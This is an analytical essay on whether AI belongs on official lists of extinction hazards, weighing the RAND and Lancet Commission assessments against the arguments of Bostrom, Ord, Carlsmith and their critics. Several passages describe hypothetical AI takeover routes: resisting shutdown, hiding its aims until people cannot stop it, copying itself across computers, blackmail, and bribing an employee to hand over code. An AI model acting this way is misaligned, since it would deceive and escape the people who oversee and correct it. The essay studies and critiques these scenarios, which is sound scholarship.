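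That strong verdict has little support. The footnote to the 30-year judgement cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in the abilities of language models are real. Neither subject settles how capable AI could become by the 2050s. A lack of evidence for a takeover is also not evidence against one, as the text acknowledges elsewhere in warning that low confidence does not mean low probability.

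Besides its doubts about disempowerment, RAND found "simply inadequate evidence" that the chaos AI adds to existing problems would lead to global catastrophic risks within the assessment's time frame. AI is among the six hazards because Homeland Security included it in the commission, not because RAND found it likely to cause a catastrophe; RAND found little evidence either way.

The assessment quotes other people's estimates but does not adopt any of them. In surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction". A similar survey from 2019 produced 2 per cent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. Willis and colleagues treat these results as a sign of what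 people in the field believe and as a reason for more research.

They are less consistent about the trend. One table marks the risk from AI as "increasing", and another says it will grow as AI becomes more capable and widely used. The text beside the first table names three hazards that appear to be increasing, but AI is not among them. It also includes a caution missing from the table, that the uncertainties make any change hard to determine with confidence. The tables and the text are compatible if the authors meant that the risk is probably growing by an unknown amount.

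The assessment suggests preventing an AI catastrophe through safer systems, human oversight, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, or a pause in development until safety rules exist, but it offers no way to reduce the severity of the effects. Its entry for response and recovery is "not applicable", because the pathways to catastrophe are too poorly defined to plan for.

This fits badly with an Act so concerned with the aftermath of disasters, and with the assessment's own account of AI. Planners would have so little to prepare only if the AI itself took over. If AI instead does its damage mainly by making wars and pandemics more likely, preparations for those would help here too. Stockpiled food would feed the survivors of a nuclear war whether or not software had caused it, and a vaccine could protect people from a virus whether a person or an AI had designed it.

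### The Lancet Commission's seventeen threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health approached the subject through public health. Its co-chairs are Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the U.N. Population Fund. When they announced the project in December 2022, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, obesity and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and allowed for other threats that might emerge. AI was not on that list, so it seems to have been added during the Commission's work, as it was added to the American list under the heading of emerging technologies.

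The Commission presented 17 threats in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, quotes its paper as giving two of them "extinction potential" between now and 2100, despite their low probability: malicious AI, including its use to create bioweapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. The other fifteen are "major catastrophic" threats:

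- air pollution, climate change and naturally occurring pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance, high blood pressure, obesity, smoking and high alcohol use
- childhood malnutrition, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- low educational attainment, income inequality, conventional armed conflict and the collapse of international health aid

The Commission measured these fifteen threats in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for a year with an illness that halves a person's health counts as half a DALY. To qualify, a threat had to account for more than 1 billion DALYs that better policy could avoid between 2025 and 2100. The Commission estimated the avoidable DALYs for each threat by modelling the best and worst plausible futures and taking the difference.

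For obesity, a category that includes poor diet and inactivity, the difference is 23.1 billion DALYs. The Commission estimates that COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs, so 1 billion is equivalent to two such pandemics and the obesity figure to about 46. The obesity figure averages around 300 million DALYs, or three-fifths of a COVID-19 pandemic, every year until 2100. Under the baseline forecast, all disease and injury together would account for 246 billion DALYs.

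The 23.1 billion is the difference between two hypothetical futures, and the 246 billion is the expected burden in a third, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that obesity accounts for 9 per cent of the total. The figures for the separate threats can't be added together either. Better schooling, for example, may also reduce smoking, so adding the figures for both would count the same years of life twice.

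The criterion has been reported in two versions. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes Kanem at the launch as saying that each of the fifteen would cause a billion DALYs in the "reference scenario", the future the Commission expects. The paper, as Dockrill reports it, counts only DALYs that are potentially avoidable. A disease causing enormous suffering that no policy would change could therefore meet the first version but not the second. The paper's version fits better with the Commission's aim, which Kanem described as covering the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still affect.

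Kanem called this approach "deliberately inclusive" and said that it explained why obesity and low educational attainment appear on the same list as nuclear war. Willis and colleagues had discussed the opposite case, a major cause of death that such lists leave out. Cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year, well over a common threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe, but lists of catastrophic risks omit it because civilisation continues despite it. They quoted a warning by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković that it would be "perverse" if the study of possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

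### Does AI pass the Commission's own tests?

The Commission could model obesity from decades of data, but it had no historical record for the extinction threats. For those, according to Anderson, it relied on expert opinion and on "superforecasters", people whose predictions have proved unusually accurate. The figures came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the AI specialists at 3 per cent.

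The experts appear to be the same 80 people whom Willis and colleagues cited in 2024. If so, the specialists' figure may rest on only about 32 of them. RAND took that study as a reason for further research. Two years later the Commission drew on it for one of the two most serious threats on its list, although the experts had made their judgements four years earlier.

The Commission recognised that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory also cause extinction, but left them out because such disasters were so unlikely this century. Kanem's phrase at the launch, a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century", cannot explain why AI was listed and asteroids were not, since the risk from an asteroid is not zero either. The distinction is justified only if AI is likely enough to cause extinction this century.

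As a rough calculation, suppose that extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion DALYs in all. At the superforecasters' probability of 0.4 per cent, the expected loss is about 1.3 billion DALYs, just above the threshold for the other fifteen threats. At the specialists' 3 per cent, it is nearly 10 billion. For an asteroid more than a kilometre across, Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000 per century gives under 3 million, even if every such strike killed everyone.

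On these assumptions, the Commission was right to treat AI and asteroids differently. But the superforecasters' figure is only just above the threshold. AI would fall below it if the chance of extinction were under about 0.3 per cent, and nobody can tell 0.3 from 0.4 per cent for an event without precedent. Smaller attacks strengthen the case that AI meets the threshold, since a single attack that killed 25 million people would cause a billion DALYs by the same calculation.

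At RAND's rate, the chance of a supereruption by 2100 is about 1 in 200, slightly higher than the superforecasters' 1 in 250 for extinction through AI. A supereruption is therefore likely enough to list if AI is. The better reason for leaving it out is that people would probably survive. A supereruption would have to kill more than half of humanity to reach an expected loss of a billion DALYs.

Some scientists fear that natural defences would not recognise mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. The Commission left it out because nobody has made such an organism and it is too early to put a number on the danger. AI passes this test in the sense that AI systems exist, but the threat on the list is an AI-assisted attack that could kill everyone, and no one is known to have built a weapon capable of that.

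It is also not clear that the risk from AI can be quantified while the risk from mirror life cannot. The estimate for AI came from a panel of forecasters, who could be asked about mirror life too. The Commission might reply that forecasters have more to go on with AI because it is already in wide use and improving. That is a reasonable defence, but it concerns the quality of people's judgement, which is not a criterion in the rule as reported.

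The number also fits the threat poorly, because the Commission's wording covers malicious use but not misalignment. Anderson describes the tournament figures as estimates of "AI-driven human extinction", which would naturally include extinction caused by a system that escaped human control. If the forecasters understood the question that way, the share for malicious use alone must be smaller than 0.4 per cent, and the threat could fall below the billion-DALY line. An estimate that matched the entry would require a separate question about deliberate attacks.

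The narrow wording plausibly has a practical reason. Health ministries are familiar with bioweapons, and two of the Commission's three main recommendations, better-prepared health systems and a permanent monitor of global threats, would help against an engineered disease but much less against a superintelligence. The third is far more investment in innovation in areas such as health, climate and technology.

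The Commission's other extinction threat is nuclear war, which it put in its highest category together with the famine that would follow. Willis and colleagues concluded that a nuclear war with existing or foreseeable arsenals was unlikely to cause human extinction, although their summary table says that severe ecological damage "could" do so. Since the two assessments differ even after decades of research on the effects of nuclear weapons, agreement about AI can hardly be expected.

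### Headlines and reactions

News headlines differed in which extinction threat they put first. bdnews24's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) began with nuclear war. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) left nuclear war out of its headline, although the article's web address still contains a version that begins with it. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) named both, with AI first.

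The sentence that Dockrill quotes from the paper puts malicious AI before nuclear conflict, so the order is not in itself a distortion. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* lists malicious AI first among its examples, followed by pandemics, conventional war and antimicrobial resistance. Nothing in either text suggests that the order is a ranking.

The headlines leave out the low probability. "May end humanity by 2100" is compatible with the superforecasters' estimate, but few readers would guess that the estimate is only 1 in 250. Common Dreams added a line under its headline saying that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

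The science writer Julian Cribb went further than the news reports in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (2026), describing all 17 threats as "immediate" and calling the Commission's work the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of extinction this century "based on current data". The claim about current data is wrong for AI, because the likelihood came from the judgement of forecasters in 2022. Many of the current data in the study concern conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure, which are not expected to cause extinction. Cribb also counts climate breakdown as an extinction risk in later centuries, whereas Pielke stresses that the RAND assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk.

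Murray emphasised that people can still act on all 17 threats, and panellists at the launch drily described the fifteen without extinction potential as "among the less dramatic major catastrophes". Anderson, who covered the event for Health Policy Watch, focused more on how uncertain the warning was. He noted that the report does not name the forecasters, and he compared their figures with much higher ones from the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written a month earlier that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anderson pointed out that this was over three times what the Commission's specialists gave for the whole century. But Hubinger's estimate covers any way AI might kill everyone, including a loss of control, which the Commission did not list.

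## The case for listing AI as an extinction hazard

Most of those who want AI listed as an extinction hazard give loss of human control as their main reason, although the Lancet Commission left it off its list and RAND found no compelling evidence that people could lose control of AI within 30 years. They argue that a list of possible catastrophes has to include some that have never happened, and that a very capable system with the wrong aims would have reasons to gain power over people. They add that even a small chance of human extinction is a very large expected loss, and that listing AI has little downside.

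### Why a list should include events without precedent

In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, Bostrom had already made the 2015 report's point that nobody can learn from an extinction. If report writers listed only dangers whose worst outcome had already happened, they could never list a cause of human extinction in time. Even the evidence for asteroids is indirect, since the one that struck 66 million years ago wiped out other species.

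In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) uses "risk" in a subjective sense, meaning what people should fear given what they know. By this standard the first atomic test was an existential risk, even though Teller's fear that it would ignite the atmosphere was unfounded. Bostrom compares such cases to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell whether it does should treat the cave as unsafe. He adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

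Baum (2022) finds flaws in the argument that humanity's long survival shows natural hazards are a minor threat. Early humans survived eruptions and impacts, but he argues that this is weak evidence of how a fragile, interconnected civilisation would cope with them. If he is right, the historical record is a weaker guide to risk even for hazards that have one.

A lack of precedent should not disqualify a danger, but that principle doesn't help a report choose among the many unprecedented dangers people can imagine. Bostrom's 2002 essay ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by likelihood, as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, one place below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely. To justify listing AI but not the simulation, a report needs to explain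 how AI would cause the catastrophe.

### Why a capable system might seek power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, built that account from two claims. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could excel at all three while its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom claims only that intelligence would not give such a machine better aims, not that engineers will build one.

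The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Armstrong later argued this about intelligence and resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running and nobody changes its goal. It can pursue both of these aims without fearing death or hating people.

A modest goal does not necessarily remove the problem. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued. Bostrom concludes that such agents would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to themselves. The pi machine might cooperate with people for years, then destroy them once it expected to get more digits by doing so. He acknowledges that rival agents with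 similar powers would complicate this reasoning.

Ord applied the argument to the way engineers train AI. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract in Nautilus from his book *The Precipice*, starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to obtain reward. He argues that human values are too complex to write down as a reward, and that researchers cannot yet infer them fully from behaviour, so any attempt to capture them will produce a flawed copy. A sufficiently intelligent system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would collect little reward while off. It would have similar reasons to prevent people from altering its reward, and to hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it.

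Sceptics object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely realise that nobody wanted this. Ord agrees, but argues that the machine would deceive us because it had noticed the difference between its goals and ours. Researchers do not know how to build a system that would respond to that discovery by changing its own goals.

Ord also describes how an AI might take over. It could copy itself onto thousands of insecure computers, hijack millions more, use them to steal money, and pay or blackmail people. Human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet, and none of them requires a robot. Ord's account of how the system would get from something like a criminal empire to control of the world is much less definite. He suggests that it might improve its own intelligence, invent weapons or manipulate national leaders. He wrote in 2020 that no AI of the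 time could do any of this.

The LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces Ord's chapter at greater length, including his description of AI as "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". Ord also acknowledges that a takeover need not kill everyone, since people might live on without any control over their future. His argument therefore supports listing AI as an existential risk in the wide sense better than as an extinction hazard. To argue that a takeover would lead to extinction, he would need something like Bostrom's further claim that the system would gain by removing people or by using the resources they need to live.

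### The argument in its current form

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered whether all of the following would hold by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, pursuing goals through plans.
- There are strong incentives to build them.
- It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
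- Some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six together. Small changes in these probabilities make a large difference to the result. If each premise is 60 per cent likely, the total is just under 5 per cent, and at 70 per cent each it is nearly 12. Carlsmith's own total was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10 by May 2022. His argument is easier to criticise than Ord's story because readers can identify the premise they think is wrong. Like Ord, though, he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, and none of the six premises requires that anyone die.

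Philosophers have since examined whether most agents would find power useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models an agent that has random goals and always chooses what best serves them. For example, one option might lead to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later among three different ones. The agent's favourite of the four outcomes will be among the three 75 per cent of the time, so it will usually prefer the option that leaves it more choices.

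Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal on several definitions of power. But he proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give, and in those cases the theory makes no prediction. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the situation that worries Bostrom and Ord. Tarsney defends only this part of the case. The case also requires that engineers cannot be confident of having removed the tendency to seek power before they release a system, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic. He is unsure how hard it will be to remove the tendency.

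Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that finding something useful is different from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, a wide range of AI agents would have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own power. Slight misalignment would not be enough, since a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but do no harm.

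He also thinks the standard examples come from systems too simple to prove much. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in surroundings full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad contrasts this with language models, which are trained on a vast range of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

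Thorstad is right that the argument needs the stronger claim. Random goals are a fair way to represent ignorance, but engineers do not choose goals at random. His test of GPT-4o is less persuasive, because Ord already assumes that a dangerous system would understand what people want. A good answer in a conversation shows understanding, but it is little evidence of what a system would do if it could gain by acting otherwise. The comparison with bank robbery has a similar weakness. Thorstad has scruples that keep him from robbing banks, but whether training gives an AI scruples that hold under temptation is the question in dispute.

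*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI systems may soon replace people in the most valuable kinds of work, including AI research, and that companies could run thousands or even hundreds of millions of copies of one good AI engineer. Because AI does the work well, people would already have put it in crucial positions, and a misaligned system would start from there rather than having to steal its first computers and money, as the system in Ord's story does. Ord wrote in 2020 that cautious and sceptical researchers alike thought human-level AI was decades away, whereas 80,000 Hours finds it "surprisingly plausible" within ten years.

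### Two reviews that put AI beside natural hazards

In a 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh examines what could kill everyone and how likely it is. He concludes that the likelihood is "extremely low" for natural threats, where the data are best. Volcanologists, for instance, doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction. Threats that people create are far more uncertain. Among the AI scenarios, he regards the loss of control over a superhuman system as the one most directly linked to extinction, but notes that many leading researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely. He gives no probability of his own.

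This supports listing AI, because several more familiar hazards look less likely to kill everyone once researchers examine how that would happen. But AI may seem more threatening than other hazards partly because less is known about it. Scientists can model the smoke from burning cities and estimate how many people would starve, but they have no comparable model of a superintelligence.

In the 2022 survey of four risks that PreventionWeb summarised, the economists Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher reported estimates for solar storms. Studies put the worldwide cost of a long American blackout from such a storm at between 0.5 trillion and 2.7 trillion dollars, and a solar flare large enough to threaten extinction may occur once in 20 million years. For misaligned AI, Noy and Uher found no estimates of specific economic effects or of what it would cost to reduce the risk. They considered this hardly surprising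 because the danger is "so speculative and unpredictable".

Noy and Uher based their ranking of AI as the top risk on Ord's estimate, a 2008 survey from Bostrom's institute and the work of two other risk researchers, so it fairly reflects what specialists in the field believed but adds little independent evidence. They argue, correctly, that a speculative literature does not make these risks any less real, but readers still need some other reason to think that they are real.

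### Counting expected deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing them all within a century, the expected number of deaths is 8.2 million. This is an average over possible futures, of which one in 1,000 ends with AI killing everyone. It leaves out future generations and any smaller disasters that AI might cause.

The same calculation for asteroids, using Ord's probability of 1 in 120,000 for a large impact, gives about 68,000 expected deaths, even if every such impact killed everyone. The figure for AI is 120 times as high, although the probability used is only a hundredth of Ord's own estimate. Ord concludes that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one. Anyone who wants to list asteroids but not AI must either believe that the chance of extinction from AI is well below 0.1 per cent or refuse to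 compare a measured probability with a guessed one.

But the calculation does not show that AI is the world's most serious problem. Spread over a century, 8.2 million deaths come to 82,000 a year, while cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year. Even with Ord's estimate of 10 per cent, the average would be 8.2 million a year. Those who rank AI above every other problem need a further argument, and the usual one concerns people who have not yet been born.

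Bostrom takes the argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. By Bostrom's calculation, if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10 million billion lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

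He also considers a future in which minds run on computers across much of the universe, with room for at least 10^52 lives. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. On that basis, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His own inputs give a figure ten billion times larger.) Like the "infinite impact" of the 2015 report, numbers this large outweigh any competing consideration. The calculation also counts a life equally whether or not it has begun, an assumption that Bostrom adopts as a simplification and many philosophers reject.

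### Pascal's mugging

The main objection to this reasoning is known as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises his offer until the promised sum multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest exceeds what is in the wallet. If Pascal always follows expected value, he has to hand over the wallet, and do the same for any other stranger who promises enough. Critics argue that multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous loss can likewise justify anything.

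Bostrom's calculations about future lives are open to this objection. By his reasoning, a research project with a minuscule chance of preventing extinction is better than a programme certain to save a billion people, but nobody can tell whether that chance is a billionth of a billionth or zero. The economist Martin Weitzman, whom Noy and Uher quote, described such extreme cases as a "race" between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise. The mugger wins this race because he can make the damages rise as fast as he likes.

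He cannot do so if only people now alive count. The loss is then at most 8.2 billion deaths, and a probability of one in a trillion gives less than a hundredth of an expected death. The estimate of 8.2 million expected deaths may be wrong because the probability of 0.1 per cent is wrong, but it does not rely on an unlimited loss to offset a negligible chance.

Defenders mostly reply that their probabilities are not tiny. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* puts the risk at more than 10 per cent, and Ord puts it at 10 per cent over a century. Many of the AI researchers surveyed also gave figures of several per cent. People insure their houses against much less likely events, and a one-in-ten chance of disaster is serious even without considering trillions of descendants.

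This is a good reply if the probabilities are credible. Carlsmith's and Ord's figures are judgments of how convincing they find arguments like the ones above, not measurements, so a reader who accepts Thorstad's objection will arrive at a much lower number. To show that this isn't a Pascal's mugging, defenders have to show that the mechanism is plausible, which they can't do by pointing to the size of the loss.

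Bostrom argues against very low risk estimates on the grounds that the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is badly wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original estimate. Anyone who claims that the risk from AI is negligible therefore has to be extremely sure of their reasoning. But the same argument applies to other exotic dangers, including the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody will switch off. It is a reason not to dismiss AI risk with great confidence, but it doesn't come close to establishing a figure like 10 per cent.

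The reply also depends on what people can do about the danger. Even if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the chance that a particular project prevents it might be minute, and then the Pascal's mugging objection would apply again. If a research programme lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent, it would save an expected 820,000 of the people now alive, which would justify a large budget even without counting future generations. People would also have to judge without data whether any programme could achieve even that reduction.

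### What a place on the list costs

Listing AI in a report takes up a chapter and some of the readers' attention, but defenders expect it to lead to more research and closer monitoring. Bostrom argued in 2002 that markets will tend to neglect extinction risks, because reducing them benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important dangers from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. The search for large asteroids shows that attention to a hazard can improve monitoring. AI has no equivalent of a sky survey, but researchers can test each new system for signs of the behaviour that Bostrom and Ord predicted.

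*Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, gives a reason for keeping AI on the same list as supervolcanoes and asteroids. It treats them as a single class of problems and argues that health systems would be more resilient if public health experts worked more closely with researchers who study these risks. Like the preparations that Congress ordered, this resilience would help much less if an AI system itself took control.

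The drawbacks of listing AI as an extinction hazard depend on what governments do next. Ord said his argument was a reason for "proceeding with due caution", not for giving up AI, and noted in 2020 that people who shared his concern typically wanted research on alignment rather than regulation. Three years later, leading AI researchers signed the open letter calling for a six-month halt. Bostrom had gone further in a 2002 essay, calling for decisive preventive action despite its moral and economic costs and arguing that respect for national sovereignty could not excuse a failure to act. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that critics warn such high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive military attacks or authoritarian government.

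## The case that the listing is speculation

Critics who call the AI entry speculative make at least four objections. One is that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. Another is that AI does not belong in a table with asteroids, whose orbits astronomers can calculate. Thorstad argues that the expected leap to superintelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Others expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, which would give people time to correct mistakes. The objections are independent of one another, and AI's progress up to 2026 has weakened some much more than others.

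### No stated route to extinction

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, responded to the Statement on AI Risk in the week it appeared. In an essay that Freethink reprinted as *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, he wrote that many of the signatories were solid scientists who meant well, but that they had given "no tangible scenario" for human extinction. He reviewed the eight kinds of risk on the Center for AI Safety's website, which included propaganda and oppressive government, and thought only the use of AI for weapons might kill everyone. The main concern listed under weapons was chemical weapons, which treaties already ban.

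Cristianini argued that extinction is a very specific event, since all eight billion people have to die. He thought anyone who warns of it should give the public an equally specific explanation, which the signatories had not done. He concluded that they had spread alarm without telling anyone what to do about it, though he did not conclude that AI was safe. The computer scientist Andrew Ng was blunter in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), writing, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He promised to talk to people who thought they understood.

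A common reply is that Cristianini's demand for an explanation is unfair. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to name the moves, and Russell makes a similar point with his chimpanzees. But the beginner can expect to lose because many other beginners have lost. Nobody has a record of people competing with superintelligences, so anyone who uses the analogy is assuming much of what Cristianini wanted explained.

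Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tried to meet the demand directly. They wrote the paper for people who respond to warnings of extinction with "But how?" They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Each of the five categories comes with a story:

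- **Nobody.** Robots win legal rights, take over the economy and outvote people. Solar panels on farmland pay better than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve.
- **A state.** Governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each attack triggers another until almost everyone is dead.
- **An institution.** A robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, keeping a vaccine for its own staff.
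- **Individuals.** Terrorists rehearse the murder of humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works, then carry it out.
- **An AI.** A social media system bribes and frightens an employee into handing over the code of a more capable AI. The two seize the internet and win a war. Once robots can run the economy, they use the surviving people as building material and fuel.

Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are exhaustive, as they say, because every killing is either intended or not. The same five would cover omnicide by any other technology, so their completeness is no evidence about AI. The argument therefore depends on the stories, and Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to them. Only the story about an AI clearly ends with nobody alive. In the other four, "most", "almost all" or "most or all" people die, which would be a catastrophe but not necessarily the extinction that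 Cristianini asked about.

The stories also give the least detail about the steps a sceptic would question most. The terrorists practise until they have solved every problem, but readers never learn what the problems were. Some of this vagueness is excusable, because a complete account of how to kill everyone with a virus would also be a set of instructions. That reason applies less to the steps before the killing, such as how two AI systems take over the internet.

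Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, concedes that there is a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts and charts six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In the chart for weapons, the hazard is a model that can help make them, the event is the release of an agent such as a virus, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A government can try to block each step, so the chart is more useful to it than a story. But Chin counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so a pathway can be complete and still stop far short of extinction.

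Three years after Cristianini's essay, the public answer to how AI could kill everyone had not become much more specific. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, said that a rogue system could "in theory" help to develop biological or chemical weapons, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation.

Cristianini's complaint is weaker now that scenarios exist, but its central point still holds. More capable AI makes several of the steps easier to believe, but how the last survivors would die remains unexplained. His argument gives reason to doubt the word "extinction" in an AI entry, but much less reason to leave AI off a list of global catastrophes.

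### A row in the same table as asteroids

Readers tend to assume that the rows of a table are alike. Critics argue that when a report lists AI next to asteroids and pandemics, the AI risk therefore seems as credible as those hazards, which have been measured. Because AI has no record or physical model behind it, these critics consider listing it there a category error.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who study how societies assess new technologies, make the closest academic version of this case. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They write that nobody can verify or falsify such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Some of the papers are easy to criticize. One predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history into the periods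 before and after machines become self-conscious.

But the case for listing AI doesn't need any of that. Bostrom's pi machine, for example, need not be conscious. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, expecting to find the most rigorous arguments there. That may be the wrong place to look, since Bostrom and Ord made their fullest cases in books and Carlsmith wrote a report. The review is good evidence that much of the journal literature is weak, but poor evidence about the strongest arguments. Parts of those arguments can be tested, for example by checking whether AI systems resist being switched off.

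The critics have better support in an observation by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, that people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Suppose they start by giving five dangers a 10 per cent chance each. They study four of them closely and lower each estimate to 1 in 1,000. The fifth is too hard to study, so its estimate stays at 10 per cent. It now looks 100 times as dangerous as each of the others, although nobody has learned anything about it.

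That would explain how AI could reach the top of a ranking without any new evidence that it is dangerous, but it would not show that the figure is wrong. If closer study would cut the estimate almost to zero nine times out of ten and raise it almost to certainty the tenth time, then 10 per cent is the right figure until somebody does the study. The case against the figure depends on whether 10 per cent was a reasonable starting point, which Garfinkel's observation cannot establish.

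The evidence for the other hazards is also weaker than the argument requires, since none of them has ever killed everyone. Even the 1918 influenza did not come close, so listing an engineered pandemic as an extinction hazard is also extrapolation. There are physical models of the blast and smoke from a nuclear war, but the likelihood of one depends on the decisions of a few leaders. Critics who wanted only measured risks in the table would have to remove much more than AI. The Lancet Commission applied a rule of this kind to mirror life but not to AI.

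A better remedy is to tell readers how good the evidence is for each hazard. Willis and colleagues came close to this in 2024, when they discussed the quality of the evidence for every hazard and printed no probability for AI. The critics have a good argument against tables like the Global Challenges Foundation's from 2015, which put a range for AI beside an asteroid figure given to five decimal places, but that argument doesn't show that a list of hazards should omit AI.

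### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that fast growth seldom lasts. A well-known 1960 paper extrapolated world population growth in the same way and arrived at an infinite population by 2026.

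He argues that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one.
- One slow step can hold up everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times as fast.
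- Matter and energy set limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- More computing power brings modest returns. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has produced at best steady, linear gains.

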